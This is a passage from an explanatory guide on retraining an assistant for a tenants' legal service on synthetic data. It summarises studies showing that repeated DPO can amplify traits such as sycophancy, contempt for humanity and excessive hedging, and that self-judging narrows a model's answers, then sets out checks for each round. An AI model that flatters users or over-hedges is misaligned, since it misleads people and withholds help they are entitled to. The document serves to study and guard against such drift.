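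The closest evidence on behaviour comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026). (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The researchers trained models on a small set of examples to give them one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. Each model then answered open-ended requests for advice, and the researchers trained the next model on those answers. They scored the trait from 1 to 100 and counted it as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first trained model.

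| Training method | Starting point in each round | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | Original model | The trait persisted or faded |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Original model | The trait persisted or faded (amplified in 12 of 270 trials) |
| DPO | Original model | The trait persisted or faded |
| DPO | Previous round's model | The trait often grew, in some runs to an extreme |

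Fine-tuning on answers rarely amplified a trait, and small changes could make the amplification disappear. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 examples it had faded almost completely by the sixth round. When the researchers repeated the later rounds of the 24-example case with different random seeds, none of ten attempts reproduced the growth, compared with five of ten for sycophancy. Amplification also tended to make the answers visibly worse, and the most superstitious model ended up writing mostly emojis.

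DPO was more worrying when each round continued from the previous one. The answers stayed fairly coherent as the trait grew, although the sentences became much shorter. This set-up was more one-sided than real preference labels because it always preferred the newest model's answers and rejected the original model's, which pushed the training in the same direction every round.

The earlier formula for a biased judge shows how quickly this can build up. Each round that starts from the previous round's model, and measures the penalty from there, multiplies the odds of a confident answer again:

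odds after k rounds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(k/β)

If a judge picks the confident answer 52% of the time (p = 0.52), β is 0.5, and the assistant starts out confident half the time, one round raises the confident share to 54%, as before. Five rounds raise it to 69% and ten to 83%. If the team restarts from the base model each round, every round ends at 54%. Roe and colleagues also found that restarting removed nearly all the amplification. The exception was training with a constant learning rate on a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

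These experiments used small datasets, single-turn questions and models from only two families. They also didn't filter the data against a specification. Such a filter could suppress a trait or, with a biased judge, reinforce it. The results still suggest that the tenants' team can retrain on synthetic demonstrations without much risk of amplifying a trait, but should avoid long chains of preference training. Roe and colleagues advise developers to watch for traits that people tend to rate highly, including excessive hedging, which was already a risk under version 2.

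### Models that judge themselves

If the tenants' assistant judged its own answers, the judge would no longer provide outside information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version of this, where an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Using this reward in the usual formula for preference training raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the results.

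Suppose the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer, with β = 1. If it starts out choosing the correct answer 60% of the time, that rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If it starts at 40%, the figure falls to 31%, 16% and 4%. Judging itself makes the model's answers more consistent and less varied, which raises accuracy on questions it usually gets right and lowers it on the others.

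A model prompted with the specification is a better judge of examples than raw probability, because the rules add information from outside the model. The model can still misinterpret the rules, and if it also wrote the examples, it is likely to make the same mistake in both roles.

Few studies measure such biases round by round. Roe and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that certain kinds of repeated training amplify a model's existing biases, and observed this with a preference for long answers. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who found that training models on their own output could make their writing more fluent while strengthening their preference for it. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites evidence that vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning become less diverse over successive rounds of synthetic text. None of this work tracks how well a model follows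 a written specification from one round to the next, so a team that trains repeatedly has to measure that itself.

### Checks for every round

The tenants' team should permanently keep its original human data, including tenants' real messages and the lawyers' labels and notes. If a later model goes wrong, the team can then restart from data that no model has altered. Shumailov and colleagues also stress that developers need continued access to original data.

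The records for each example should include the name and training history of the model that generated it. If the version 2 assistant wrote an example, the team needs to know which models wrote and judged the data that trained version 2. Otherwise, the team can't trace a mistake found in one judge to the later datasets it affected. These records also let the team limit the share of examples that come from its own assistants.

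Average quality is a poor warning sign because rare cases disappear first. *SynthSentry* (2026) recommends measures that are sensitive to the rarest content, and notes that a model's text can stay fluent while its facts get worse. The team can count examples for each kind of dispute as well as for each rule. Setting a minimum for every kind, such as 20 houseboat prompts, prevents the random losses described earlier. This doesn't protect kinds of dispute missing from the team's list, so the team should regularly compare the list with new messages from tenants.

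The team should test each assistant on human-labelled questions and compare its accuracy with that of both the first assistant and the previous one. With 300 questions and accuracy of about 90%, a drop of 1 point per round would be smaller than the margin of error, but after five rounds the drop would total 5 points. Adding some newly labelled questions each round helps show whether the team has gradually adapted its pipeline to the old ones. Changes in the specification make these comparisons harder, so the comparison with the first assistant should use only questions whose correct answer has stayed the same.

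If accuracy or variety has fallen, another round with the same judge is unlikely to fix it. The team should go back to the last good dataset, have the lawyers read the affected examples, and correct the judge before generating more data.
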